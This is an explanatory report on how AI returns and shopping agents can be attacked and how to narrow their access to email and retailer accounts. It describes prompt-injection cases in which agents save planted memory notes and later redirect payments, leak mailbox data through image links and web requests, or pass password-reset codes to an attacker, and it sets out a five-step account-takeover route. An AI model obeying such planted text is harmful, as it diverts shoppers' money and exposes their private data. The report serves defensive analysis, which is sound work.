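A return can take weeks, so an agent has to keep notes between sessions and run periodically to check whether the refund has arrived. An attacker can use either ability to keep influencing the agent after it has processed the message that delivered the attack.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 attacks on simulated errands such as shopping, banking and managing email. In 35 of them, the harm had to occur in the same session. In 36, the attacker tried to add a false note to the agent's long-term memory, where it would wait for a later request from the user. In the other 30, the attacker tried to add a task to the agent's schedule, which the agent carries out with nobody present.

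An attack that persists has to succeed twice. The agent must save the malicious note, and it must later act on it:

attack success rate = P(saved) × P(acted on, given saved)

Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, saved 66.7% of the false memory notes and acted on 79.2% of those, so the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time overall. GPT-5.4 saved only 8.3% but acted on every note it saved. For most of the five models, the main protection was refusing to save the note. Once a note was in memory, the model tended to treat it as one of the user's own preferences.

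Across all 101 attacks, the success rate ranged from 11.9% for GPT-5.4 to 63.4% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 18.8%. The shopping attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 trials (32.5%) across the five models.

One of the shopping attacks redirected a payment. The user asked the agent to order some equipment, and one product page carried a false notice that the shop had changed where it took payment, with an instruction to remember the new recipient. Qwen3-235B saved the recipient. In a new session, the user asked for one cheap accessory, and the agent ordered a keyboard with the attacker's address as the payee, without looking at the product pages again. GPT-5.4 used the official payment address from another product page and saved nothing. No money moved, because the order was an entry in a test file. The same attack on a returns agent would change the refund destination instead of the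 payee.

Xu and colleagues ran five more sessions after each successful planting of a false note and found no steady decline in how often the agents acted on the notes. They also told three of the models that they could inspect and delete suspicious notes, but none deleted or changed any. Marking the memory as untrusted made the models save fewer malicious notes, but did little to stop them from acting on the notes they did save. Qwen3-235B acted on 79% of its saved notes without the marking and 82% with it.

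In a follow-up experiment with two models, false memory notes took effect only when the user repeated the original request, in the same or different words. They had no effect when the user asked for something different in the same field or something unrelated, in 34 cases of each. A false refund address saved by an agent would therefore be most dangerous at the shopper's next return, and would probably do no harm when she asked for a book. This limit doesn't apply to the scheduled tasks, which run without any request.

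Attack success also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers moved the memory attacks to another agent program, Hermes, success rates fell from 53% to 28% for Qwen3-235B and from 22% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the drop mainly to the models becoming more suspicious in Hermes, since its scanner caught none of the malicious files.

### A shopping application that could issue refunds

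Only one of these studies included an agent that could obtain refunds. Bazinska and colleagues built ten simulated applications, including a shopping agent called Thingularity that could search the user's purchase history, place orders, and get discounts and refunds. The attacker typed directly into its chat window and tried to make it reveal the names and descriptions of its tools, not to obtain a refund.

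Such a list would be useful to a thief because it shows what the agent can do. But the attacker in this test acted as the user, while someone attacking a shopper's returns agent would usually be an outsider writing to the shopper. The study reports no separate result for Thingularity, and nobody in it tried to steal a refund. Another of the ten applications, a legal assistant, was attacked in a way closer to how a returns agent would be. An attacker hid text in a court filing that the assistant read, aiming to make it email confidential information to an outsider.

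The study's overall results are vulnerability scores from 0 to 1, which measure how fully a model's output matched what the attacker wanted. GPT-5's score of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that 28% of attacks worked. Across the 34 models, reasoning before answering generally improved security. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones, so the maker of a returns agent can't rely on model size for protection.

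### Seven hundred and twenty attempts without a success

A much more encouraging result appeared in August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", a setting that spares users from approving actions one by one. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the figure for Opus 5 came from running each scenario ten times.

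This is good evidence that these products have improved. Every agent tested in StakeBench had an overall rate of at least 42%, although those tests used older models, different tasks and no comparable protection.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario gives less information than trying a new one. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the limit is about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test.

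Willison (2026) would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package's setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He has long argued that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

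A strict standard makes sense because even an attack that rarely works can be profitable. Suppose an attack that diverts an $80 refund works on 1% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read it, 100 shoppers lose their money and the attacker collects $8,000. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, so the attacker loses little from the 9,900 failures.

Within three weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Crosley points out that this figure rests on three or four successes in five runs, which makes it unreliable as a success rate but is enough to show that the attack is possible.

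The two results are consistent. A fixed set of tests measures how an agent handles existing attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works, so fixed tests understate the danger. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that Willison has discussed, refers to this advantage of acting after the defender.

Bazinska and colleagues give some measure of how much the quality of an attack matters. They turned their ten applications into a game in which 947 people received a score after each attempt and could try again. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, fewer than 6% of which succeeded. The 210 strongest, selected by the researchers, averaged a score of 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set released to the public. Testing an agent with the public set could easily make it seem much safer than it is.

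Even firm rules can fail against a patient attacker. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, to stop attackers from making it send out data in addresses they chose. Willison, who had admired the design, reported in July 2026 that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in it and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

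### From these tests to a return

None of these studies measured how often an attacker can divert a refund or a returned parcel. None of StakeBench's 12 attack aims or Xu and colleagues' 12 kinds of errand involves a return. The nearest equivalent is probably StakeBench's attack on order details, because changing a delivery address and changing a refund destination both mean editing one field in a form. That attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 89%, so a shopper can't infer much from it about her own agent.

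Returns are probably harder to protect than purchases. Planted text works best when it resembles the task, and a false return address looks like the information the agent is searching for. The agent also has to follow instructions from the retailer, the carrier and perhaps a marketplace seller, and it may have to remember them for weeks. A broad request from the shopper, such as "just get my money back", leaves many of the decisions to the agent.

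There are also reasons to think attacks would succeed less often against a returns agent. StakeBench delivered its attacks mostly through reviews, which a returns agent seldom needs to read. The better models of 2026 saved few of the false notes that weaker models accepted. Many products also stop for the user before a payment or a final confirmation, whereas StakeBench assumed the user would not intervene.

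The result from Trajectory Labs applies only weakly to returns agents. A screening system can learn to detect a programming agent that suddenly uploads a file of passwords, because that is plainly suspicious. But honest shoppers choose store credit or a different account from a menu every day, so to spot fraud when a returns agent makes the same choice, the system would need information about what that particular shopper wanted.

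A proper test would not be hard to design. It would need a mock shop that offers a choice of refund destinations, a mailbox that mixes false delivery notices with real ones, and a return that lasts several weeks. Attackers would need to be able to revise their messages after each failure. A developer that has not run a similar test has little basis for telling customers how safe their refunds are.

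## Access to the shopper's email

The mailbox is often the first account a shopper connects to a returns agent, because it holds the receipts. Anyone who knows the address can also send messages to it, and other services use it for password resets, login links and one-time codes, assuming that only the shopper will read them.

A returns agent seldom needs login codes or password reset links from the shopper's bank, but it can normally read them because they arrive in the same inbox as her receipts.

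### How reading mail can lead to control of other accounts

Many services let people who have forgotten a password reset it by email. The software developer Martin Fowler worries about this in particular: Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Email*, asks how hard it would be to persuade an agent that its user has forgotten a password and then intercept the reset. Suppose an attacker wants the shopper's account at the shoe shop, where she has saved her card:

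1. The attacker enters her email address on the shop's login page and asks for a password reset. He needs no secret to do this.
2. The shop emails her a reset link or a one-time code.
3. The agent finds that message, because an earlier email from the attacker told it to look for one.
4. The agent passes the link or code to the attacker, for example in a web request.
5. The attacker sets a new password and takes over the account.

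The agent never had the shoe shop password, and it changed nothing in the mailbox. Read-only access therefore limits what the agent can do to the mail, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a code the agent has read. Any other account that relies on the same address for recovery is also at risk, including accounts unrelated to shopping.

Codes often expire within minutes, so the attack works only if the agent is running when the code arrives. Some services also ask for a second proof of identity that doesn't come by email, such as a code from an app on the shopper's phone. Nobody appears to have measured how often the whole attack would succeed against a returns agent.

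Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. When the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website, instructions in the link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image, which sent it to the attacker's server. In the published example, the subject line contained a security code. Varonis lists stolen reset links and account takeover among the possible consequences, but its demonstration ended with the theft of the subject line. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

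If the agent can send mail, the attacker has a simpler way to get the code out. Fowler quotes Simon Willison's example of a friendly message that asks an assistant to forward its user's password resets to another address and then delete them. An attacker can also use the agent to write as the shopper. A small shop that handles returns by email would have little reason to doubt a message from the shopper's usual address asking it to pay the refund into a different account.

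An agent that can delete email can remove the evidence of an account takeover. Many services email a warning after a password change, and that warning may be the only sign the shopper gets. If the agent can't delete it, she has a chance of seeing it in time to call her card issuer.

### Two leaks that researchers demonstrated

The first case involved ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web at the same time. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how the company's researchers used a single email to make Deep Research leak data from the mailbox.

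In one demonstration, the user asked an agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained instructions that the user might not see, such as white text on a white background. The instructions were to find the employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and open a web page with those details in its URL. The agent did so without asking the user or showing anything on screen.

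The first versions of the email failed. The agent identified a plain request to send out personal data as malicious and treated unfamiliar web addresses as suspicious. The researchers revised the email until it worked every time in repeated tests, though they don't say how many tests they ran. One change that helped was having the model disguise the data before sending it, so that a later check didn't detect it.

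The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or an employer's network couldn't have detected the transfer. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix. The demonstration exposed only a name and an address, but Radware's shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), includes credentials among the data at risk. A returns agent with Gmail and a browser has the same access, and nearly every receipt it reads contains the shopper's home address.

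The second case, from May 2026, involved Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can read a user's mail and files and send messages. Its main protection is the user's approval. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, Cowork shows a preview and waits for consent before it sends an email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. But PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork sent messages to the user's own address or chat without asking.

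That exception was enough to leak files. A message can include an image stored on someone else's server, and the user's software fetches the image when she opens the message. The attacker's instructions made Cowork write the user a message containing such images, with download links for her files hidden in the image addresses. When she opened it, her software sent the links to the attacker, who could then download documents containing personal and financial data.

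The attack worked in all five trials. Its instructions took up five of the 81 lines in a skill, a file of directions for the agent that the user had found online and uploaded. The demonstration used a Teams message rather than an email to get data out, but PromptArmor says that opening such a message in Outlook carries the same risk.

PromptArmor presented this as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and suggested that administrators block file downloads, which would also stop people from printing the files or opening them in Word and Excel. No public fix from Microsoft has surfaced. Microsoft did mitigate a separate flaw that let attackers read Outlook mail through Cowork, on 19 August 2026, eight weeks after receiving the report, according to PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*.

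A returns agent might well be allowed to email only the shopper, to tell her that the refund has arrived. In light of the Cowork case, a developer would also have to limit what the message can contain, even though no outsider receives it. Plain text would be enough, because it has no images to fetch.

Blocking one route for stealing data does not block the others. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) reported three more attacks that used email to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim didn't need to open the email. The first attack sent data out through images, the second through documents that Copilot generated, and the third through the supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs code (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft patched the flaws between September and November. The same research team had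 found a similar flaw in Copilot the year before.

All these findings come from companies that sell security products, and none of the companies reported a real victim. Cato Networks, which published ReLeak, said it knew of no affected customers. The patches are good evidence that the flaws existed, but they don't show how often criminals use such methods.

OpenAI has since added a more general defence called Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026 and limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, which an attacker could influence. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at higher risk and said it removes some functionality. Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted text away from the model, so a false return address in an email could still mislead a returns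 agent.

### What Gmail lets an agent request

A returns agent can't ask Gmail for only the four messages about the running shoes. Google publishes the scopes that outside software can request, and none of them limits access to chosen senders or labels. These are the ones that matter most for a return:

| Gmail scope | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject | The body of the message |
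| Read-only | Read all messages and view settings | Sending, changing and deleting |
| Send | Send email as the user | Reading |
| Compose | Manage drafts and send email | General access to received mail |
| Modify | Read, write and send email | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| Full access | All of the above, plus permanent deletion | Very little |

The scope called "labels" only lets software see and edit the labels themselves. The shopper can label her four messages "shoe return", but she can't use that label to keep the agent out of the other 29,996.

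Gmail also has no scope that lets an agent write drafts without letting it send them. A cautious maker might want the agent to draft a message to the shop and leave the shopper to press "Send", but the maker's own software would have to enforce that limit.

An agent that connects as an ordinary mail program gets even more access. Such programs often use IMAP, an older standard for fetching mail, and Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists any use of IMAP under full access. An agent that only looks for receipts could therefore have permission to erase the mailbox. A returns agent doesn't need the separate scope that covers settings and filters, and an attacker could use that scope to create a filter that keeps hiding a shop's warnings long after the return is over.

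Google tells developers to request the narrowest scope they can, but its rules give them little reason to request access to headers alone rather than full messages. Both scopes are in the "restricted" category, which requires the strictest review and, if the developer stores the data on its servers, a security assessment. Permission to send mail is in a less strict category, although it may be just as dangerous for a returns agent to have.

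Gmail's closest option to single-message access is a group of scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. The scopes' names refer to the "current message", and they apply only while the user is running or using the add-on. A shopper could open her receipt and click a button to start the return, but the agent couldn't search for a receipt she was unable to find or check for the refund notice when she wasn't using the add-on.

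A maker can also set a tighter limit in its own software, for instance by showing the model only messages from the shoe shop. Planted text then couldn't make the model read mail from the bank. But a thief who stole the token from the maker could still read all 30,000 messages in the mailbox.

### Five ways to narrow access

The shopper or the maker can work around Gmail's broad scopes. The table compares five arrangements by how well they separate the mailbox's three roles.

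| Arrangement | Stored mail the agent can read | Reset links and login codes | Text from strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | All 30,000 messages | All | All |
| Headers only | Subjects and senders of all 30,000 | Codes in subject lines | Headers only |
| Separate address for purchases | Purchase mail since she opened it | Those for shops that use the address | From anyone who learns the address |
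| Forwarding of receipts alone | Four messages | None, unless one slips through | None, unless one slips through |
| Intermediary that releases order records | No messages, only records | None, if it works properly | Only what gets into a record |

**Read-only access** stops an attacker from using the agent's mail connection to send email as the shopper or delete warnings. It interferes with very few returns, mainly those the shop requires her to request by email, and she can send those requests herself. Makers therefore have little justification for asking for more access. But read-only access does not protect the privacy of her old mail, and the agent can still read password-reset links.

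Limiting how long the agent can access the mailbox would help protect password reset links and login codes. The shopper could connect the mailbox for ten minutes while the agent finds the receipt, disconnect it, and reconnect it when the refund is due. Her old messages would be just as exposed during those ten minutes, but an attacker who wanted a new login code would have to act while the mailbox was connected. With permanent access, he could try on any day the agent was running.

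**Headers-only access** hides the text of private messages and any reset links in it, but not codes in subject lines, like the one in the SearchLeak example. It also breaks most returns that depend on email. The agent could see when the shoe shop had sent a receipt and might find the order number in the subject, but the price, the terms and the link to the returns centre are usually in the body. This option would work best for an agent that already has access to the retailer account and only needs to know which shop to look in.

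**A separate address for purchases** keeps the agent away from the shopper's medical, family and bank mail. It takes some effort to set up and little afterwards. However, shops normally send receipts and password resets to the same address, so the agent could still read the reset link for any shop account registered there, which may have a saved card. Strangers are less likely to know the address, but every shop and marketplace seller she deals with may have it. The arrangement also doesn't work for purchases made before she opened the new mailbox, such as the running shoes, whose receipt went to her main address.

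**Forwarding only receipts** limits the agent's access most closely to what it needs. If the shopper forwards the four messages by hand, the agent gets only the order number, price and delivery date. But she has to find the messages herself, which is part of the work she wanted to delegate, and forward the refund notice later. She could also forward the attacker's false delivery notice by mistake.

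An automatic rule saves the shopper the work but is less precise. A rule based on the sender may pass on the shop's password resets along with its receipts. A rule based on words such as "order" or "delivery" will pass on the false notice, because its author chose those words to match. A strict rule breaks returns when a carrier or marketplace seller writes from an address the rule doesn't include, or when a shop emails a code before it shows a guest's order, though the shopper can pass on that code herself.

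**An intermediary** is a separate program that reads the mailbox and gives the agent only the shop, order number, item, price and delivery date. Li and colleagues' program, which filters data on the user's own device, works this way. The agent never receives a password reset link or a doctor's letter, and an attacker has much less room for instructions in a price or date than in an email.

The intermediary still needs access to the mailbox, so the shopper has to trust it instead of the agent. If it mistakes the false delivery notice for a real one, it may pass a false delivery date or order number to the agent in a record that looks reliable. Some returns also don't fit into a record. When shoes arrive damaged, the shop may ask for photographs and offer a partial refund over several emails. A small shop may send the return label as an attachment, or write a receipt in a format the intermediary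 can't read.

For one $80 return, forwarding by hand is probably the best choice, since it takes a couple of minutes and needs no new software. Someone who returns clothes every week will not keep that up, and would do better with an intermediary that handles the common cases and prompts her to forward anything it can't read.

### Fowler's boxed agent

Another approach lets the agent read everything but not act on the outside world. Fowler describes someone he spoke to who runs the agent in a box with read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies and other proposed actions to a text file for a person to review. The file is plain text, so an attacker can't hide instructions in its formatting.

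The design removes one part of the lethal trifecta, outward communication, but the agent still has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content. Fowler says this doesn't eliminate all risk and leaves the agent far less capable than one with full control of the mailbox. He thinks the lost capability may be worth accepting. He also acknowledges he may be alarmist, since as of February 2026 he had heard of no major security failure caused by agents handling email.

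For the running shoes, a boxed agent could find the four messages, work out when the return window closes if the receipt gives the terms, and write the order number and a reason for the return. This would save the shopper the search and some of the typing, but she would still do most of the return herself, including opening the shop's website, checking the current policy, filling in the form and booking the pickup.

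She would also have to read the file carefully. The agent might have copied a false return address from the attacker's notice, which would look no different in plain text. A link in the file could send private data to the attacker if she clicked it.

Keeping the agent offline matters most when it can read the whole mailbox. If it gets only four forwarded messages, an attacker can steal little more than the shopper's address and the details of one order, so the maker could let the agent go online to read the return policy and fill in the form. This would save the shopper more work than keeping it offline, but the agent could again choose where the $80 refund goes.

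## Access to retailer accounts and order histories

After finding the receipt, a returns agent still has to open the return, which at most shops it does inside the shopper's account. Account access also lets it see her 120 past orders and place new ones, which is far more than the return requires.

### What an order history reveals

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared standard that Google developed with several retailers, illustrates what an order record contains. According to UCP's *Order Capability*, the record lists the items, prices and delivery address, and can include the recipient's name and phone number. It also has a dated log of the delivery, with notes such as "Delivered to front door".

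A stranger could learn how a shopper lives from a few years of order records, although a single record reveals little more than the label on the box. Regular orders of glucose test strips suggest that someone at home has diabetes, and nappy sizes indicate a child's approximate age. Gift orders reveal the names and addresses of friends who never agreed to share anything with the shopper's agent. If she has her usual cat food sent to a seaside address in August, her home may be empty. A thief could also use expected delivery dates to steal parcels from her doorstep.

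These guesses can be wrong, since she might be buying the test strips for her father. How much an order history reveals also depends on the shop. A specialist shoe shop's records show her size, address and spending, while a general retailer's may also cover medicines, books and groceries.

UCP recommends, but does not require, that agent makers discard order data once they no longer need it for shopping. Shoppers have no practical way to check whether the makers do.

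### Passwords and logged-in sessions

An agent with the shopper's password can do everything she can do in her retailer account. It can buy goods with the saved card, change the delivery address, spend a gift-card balance and replace the password. The password works from any computer until she changes it, and it may also open any other accounts where she has used it.

A logged-in session is a little safer because it eventually expires and some shops ask for the password again before a sensitive change. The shopper can tell the agent to handle only the return, but the shop doesn't know about that limit and won't enforce it.

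Some agent makers store the customer's password where the model can't read it, as Meta says it does for Muse. Amazon objects that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Both statements could be true, since Meta's software may keep a password without showing it to the model. Storing the password separately prevents an attacker from tricking the model into revealing it, but doesn't restrict what the model can do once it is logged in.

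An access token can restrict that, provided the shop issues tokens and offers a scope that fits the task.

### Reading and managing orders under UCP

UCP uses OAuth to link an agent to a shopper's account, and the shop issues the token to the agent's maker, which UCP calls the platform. The protocol defines two standard scopes for orders. `order:read` lets the agent see orders, and `order:manage` covers cancellations, returns and "other modifications".

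An agent that asks for `order:manage` to return the shoes may therefore also get permission to cancel next week's delivery. The other changes it could make depend on the shop. UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* lets a shop define its own narrower scopes, so the shop could offer one just for returns. Like other scopes, this one would normally still cover all the shopper's orders.

An agent can get permission to read an order in two ways:

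- With **platform credentials**, the agent's maker identifies itself to the shop, which may let it read orders that the shopper placed through that agent. The maker already knows about these purchases, so it learns little that is new.
- With **buyer authorisation**, the shopper links her account, and the agent can read any order she owns, wherever she placed it.

The shopper bought her running shoes directly from the shop, so platform credentials would not give the agent access to the order. She would have to link her shop account, which would give the agent access to all 120 orders.

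In practice, the exposure may be smaller. UCP's order page defines only one command, Get Order, which fetches a single order by its identifier. Because the page defines no command for listing a customer's orders, an agent, or a thief with its token, would have to get the identifiers elsewhere. Emailed receipts might supply many of them, which is another reason not to connect the whole mailbox.

The scopes also don't show everything that account linking can reveal. Under UCP's identity rules, linking can bring up saved addresses, member prices and order history whichever scopes the shopper has granted. Shops may also return saved payment methods, although they are to send only what belongs to the customer and suits the current transaction.

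UCP has a permission for returns, but its order page has no command for opening one. UCP instead gives the agent a link to the retailer's site, where the shopper can see the full order and start the return. This was still true of the 25 August 2026 version. According to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*, that was the protocol's fourth release and its first since April, and no later one has surfaced. If the agent opens the link in a logged-in browser, it can again do everything the shopper can do there.

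UCP is more useful once the customer has sent the parcel back. Shops send the platform an updated order record when something changes, and the record can show whether a refund is pending, completed or failed. The shop must sign each update, and the platform must verify the signature and confirm that the order belongs to that shop. An attacker who can forge a convincing delivery email would fail these checks. The agent could therefore follow the refund for several weeks without access to the mailbox.

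The signature proves who sent the record, but the record can still contain unsafe text. On a marketplace, an outside seller may have written the product title and could have included instructions for the agent in it.

When the shopper unlinks her account through the agent, the platform must ask the shop to revoke the token, and the shop must then stop accepting that token. If the platform also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, revoking it must immediately cancel every access token obtained with it. If the shopper linked her account through an outside identity provider, revoking access there does not automatically revoke it at the shop, so UCP recommends that platforms revoke access at both.

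### Shopify's narrower interface

Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has implemented the part of UCP that reads orders. Shopify's *Order MCP* describes a single command, `get_order`, which works only for orders the agent placed itself. The shopper can't link her account to give the agent access to her other purchases. Returns start on the shop's order status page, which anyone with the URL can open but which leaves out personal details. Shopify kept the same set of capabilities when it added support for the August version of UCP.

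With this interface, an agent that bought the shoes could read the order, including the shopper's name and address, but not her orders placed elsewhere. An agent that did not buy them would see nothing, so it could not help with a purchase she had made herself. This strongly protects her privacy but makes the agent much less useful.

The interface is also of limited help while a return is in progress. Shopify usually reports a return only after the shop has processed it, and some refunds can then take up to 24 hours to appear. An agent that checked the day after the shopper posted the shoes would not see the return, and could not tell from the record whether the shop had rejected the request or not yet dealt with it.

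Shopify's access tokens last 60 minutes, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. But Shopify issues them to the agent's maker, and a token appears to cover the orders that the agent has placed for all its customers. Someone who stole the credentials the maker uses to request tokens could keep getting new ones. The thief would also need order identifiers, but the maker stores those too. A break-in at the maker could therefore affect thousands of people, even though each shopper's exposure is small.

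### A token for one return

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth standard, lets software describe the access it wants more precisely than a scope can, by attaching structured details to its request. Each entry in those details must state a type, which determines what the other fields mean. Whoever defines the type can use the standard's common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`, and add others.

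For the running shoes, the details might look like this, with invented names:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://shoeshop.example/order-return",
    "actions": ["read_order", "open_return"],
    "identifier": "order-58213",
    "item": "running-shoes-blue-size-7",
    "quantity": 1,
    "refund_to": "original_payment_method"
  }
]
```

The agent would send these details to the shop. The shop would show the shopper a page where she could allow the agent to return one blue pair for a refund to the original card. If she agreed, the shop would issue a token with those limits and check each of the agent's requests against them. The shop could also make the token expire after, say, an hour.

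Suppose the agent then reads the attacker's false delivery notice and tries to send the $80 to another account. The shop would refuse, because the token allows a refund only to the original card. It would also refuse to show the other 119 orders, change the delivery address or place a new order, and all of these refusals would happen whether or not the model detected anything suspicious.

The attacker could still get the agent to reveal the details of this one order or give the shopper a false return label. To guard against a false label, the shop could send the real one directly to her or show it in her account, so that she could compare the addresses.

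The token would also make the agent less flexible. The shopper would have to choose between her two pairs before the shop could issue it, which is probably a good thing. If she then decided on an exchange, or the shop offered a partial refund for a damaged shoe, the agent would have to ask her for another permission. The retailer would do most of the work, because it would need to define the type, build the consent page and provide a return command for the token to authorise.

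A second standard, RFC 9449, deals with stolen tokens. UCP uses bearer tokens, which normally work for whoever presents them, much like a cinema ticket. RFC 9449 instead ties a token to a cryptographic key:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. It signs its request for a token, and the shop ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With every later request, the agent sends a newly signed proof that names the web address it is contacting and the type of request.
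4. The shop checks that the proof matches both the request and the token.

An attacker who persuades the agent to put its token in a web address he controls can't use the token without the private key. But if he persuades the agent to make a harmful request itself, the agent will sign that request like any other, and only the limits in the token can stop it.

UCP already provides some protection against stolen tokens. A shop must check that a token belongs to the platform presenting it, so a thief may also need that platform's credentials. This works best for an agent that runs on its maker's servers. An agent on the shopper's phone or laptop can't keep a maker's secret safe, and UCP forbids makers from building one into it. Tying the token to a key would probably add the most protection for agents on shoppers' devices.

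The table compares what each kind of access would allow in the shoe example.

| What the agent has | Orders it can read | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | All 120 | Anything the shopper can do |
| Logged-in session | All 120 | Almost anything she can do |
| UCP `order:read` | Any of the 120 whose identifier it has | No changes to orders |
| UCP `order:read` and `order:manage` | The same | Returns, cancellations and other changes, where the shop provides commands |
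| Shopify `get_order` | Only orders the agent placed | Nothing |
| Token for one return | One | Return one pair, with the refund to the original card |

### Refunds without a parcel

Letting agents open returns can also expose retailers to fraud. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudster who lists a cheap item on a marketplace and hides instructions in its product page. A customer's agent later reads the page to find out how to return the item and follows the hidden instructions. It skips the check that the goods are on their way, supplies a made-up tracking number and triggers an immediate refund.

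Unit 42 warns that criminals could use bots to start 10,000 such returns in an hour, perhaps emptying a retailer's cash reserves before staff arrived at work. At $80 each, the refunds would total $800,000.

The scenario is hypothetical. The researchers devised it with the help of language models and report no real case or test against a working shop. The planted text relies on two commands, one to verify a return and one to pay an instant refund, but neither appears in UCP's order capability as of August 2026. In that part of the protocol, the shop adds a refund to the order as an entry that the agent can only read.

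Even if a shop had such commands, an agent could not skip a check that the shop ran on its own servers. It is also unclear why the fraudster would need prompt injection. If ordinary customers' agents follow the hidden text, the refunds go to those customers. If the fraudster controls the buyers' accounts, he can program his own bots to give false information about the parcel.

The scenario does identify a mistake that a retailer could make, which is to pay refunds based on a tracking number supplied by an agent. This would expose the retailer to fraud with or without hidden text. The retailer could check whether the carrier had scanned the parcel, but honest customers would then wait longer for their money. It would also still need people to look for decoy returns, because a scan doesn't show what is in the box. A token that authorizes only one return would not stop a fraudster who had opened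 his own accounts, because he would approve every request.

### Whether the shopper's permission is enough

Tokens depend on the retailer's cooperation, and Amazon wants to decide which agents may enter its customers' accounts. In November 2025, it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

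In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. Courthouse News quotes her description of access "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon".

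The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that the shopper is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

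The decision relied on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers (*Mondaq's Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*). ChatGPT agent, by contrast, browses from OpenAI's servers. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, so a shopper's permission might count for less with an agent of that kind.

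The court did not require Amazon to allow agents. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks how this affects users. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, Amazon might have a claim against her.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, with a message that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions its customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused the company of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

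Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge removed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon is right.

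For now, a shopper's permission seems enough to protect the maker of an agent that works like Comet from this anti-hacking claim in the Ninth Circuit. Her permission does not release her from her agreement with Amazon, and Amazon can still try to block the agent.
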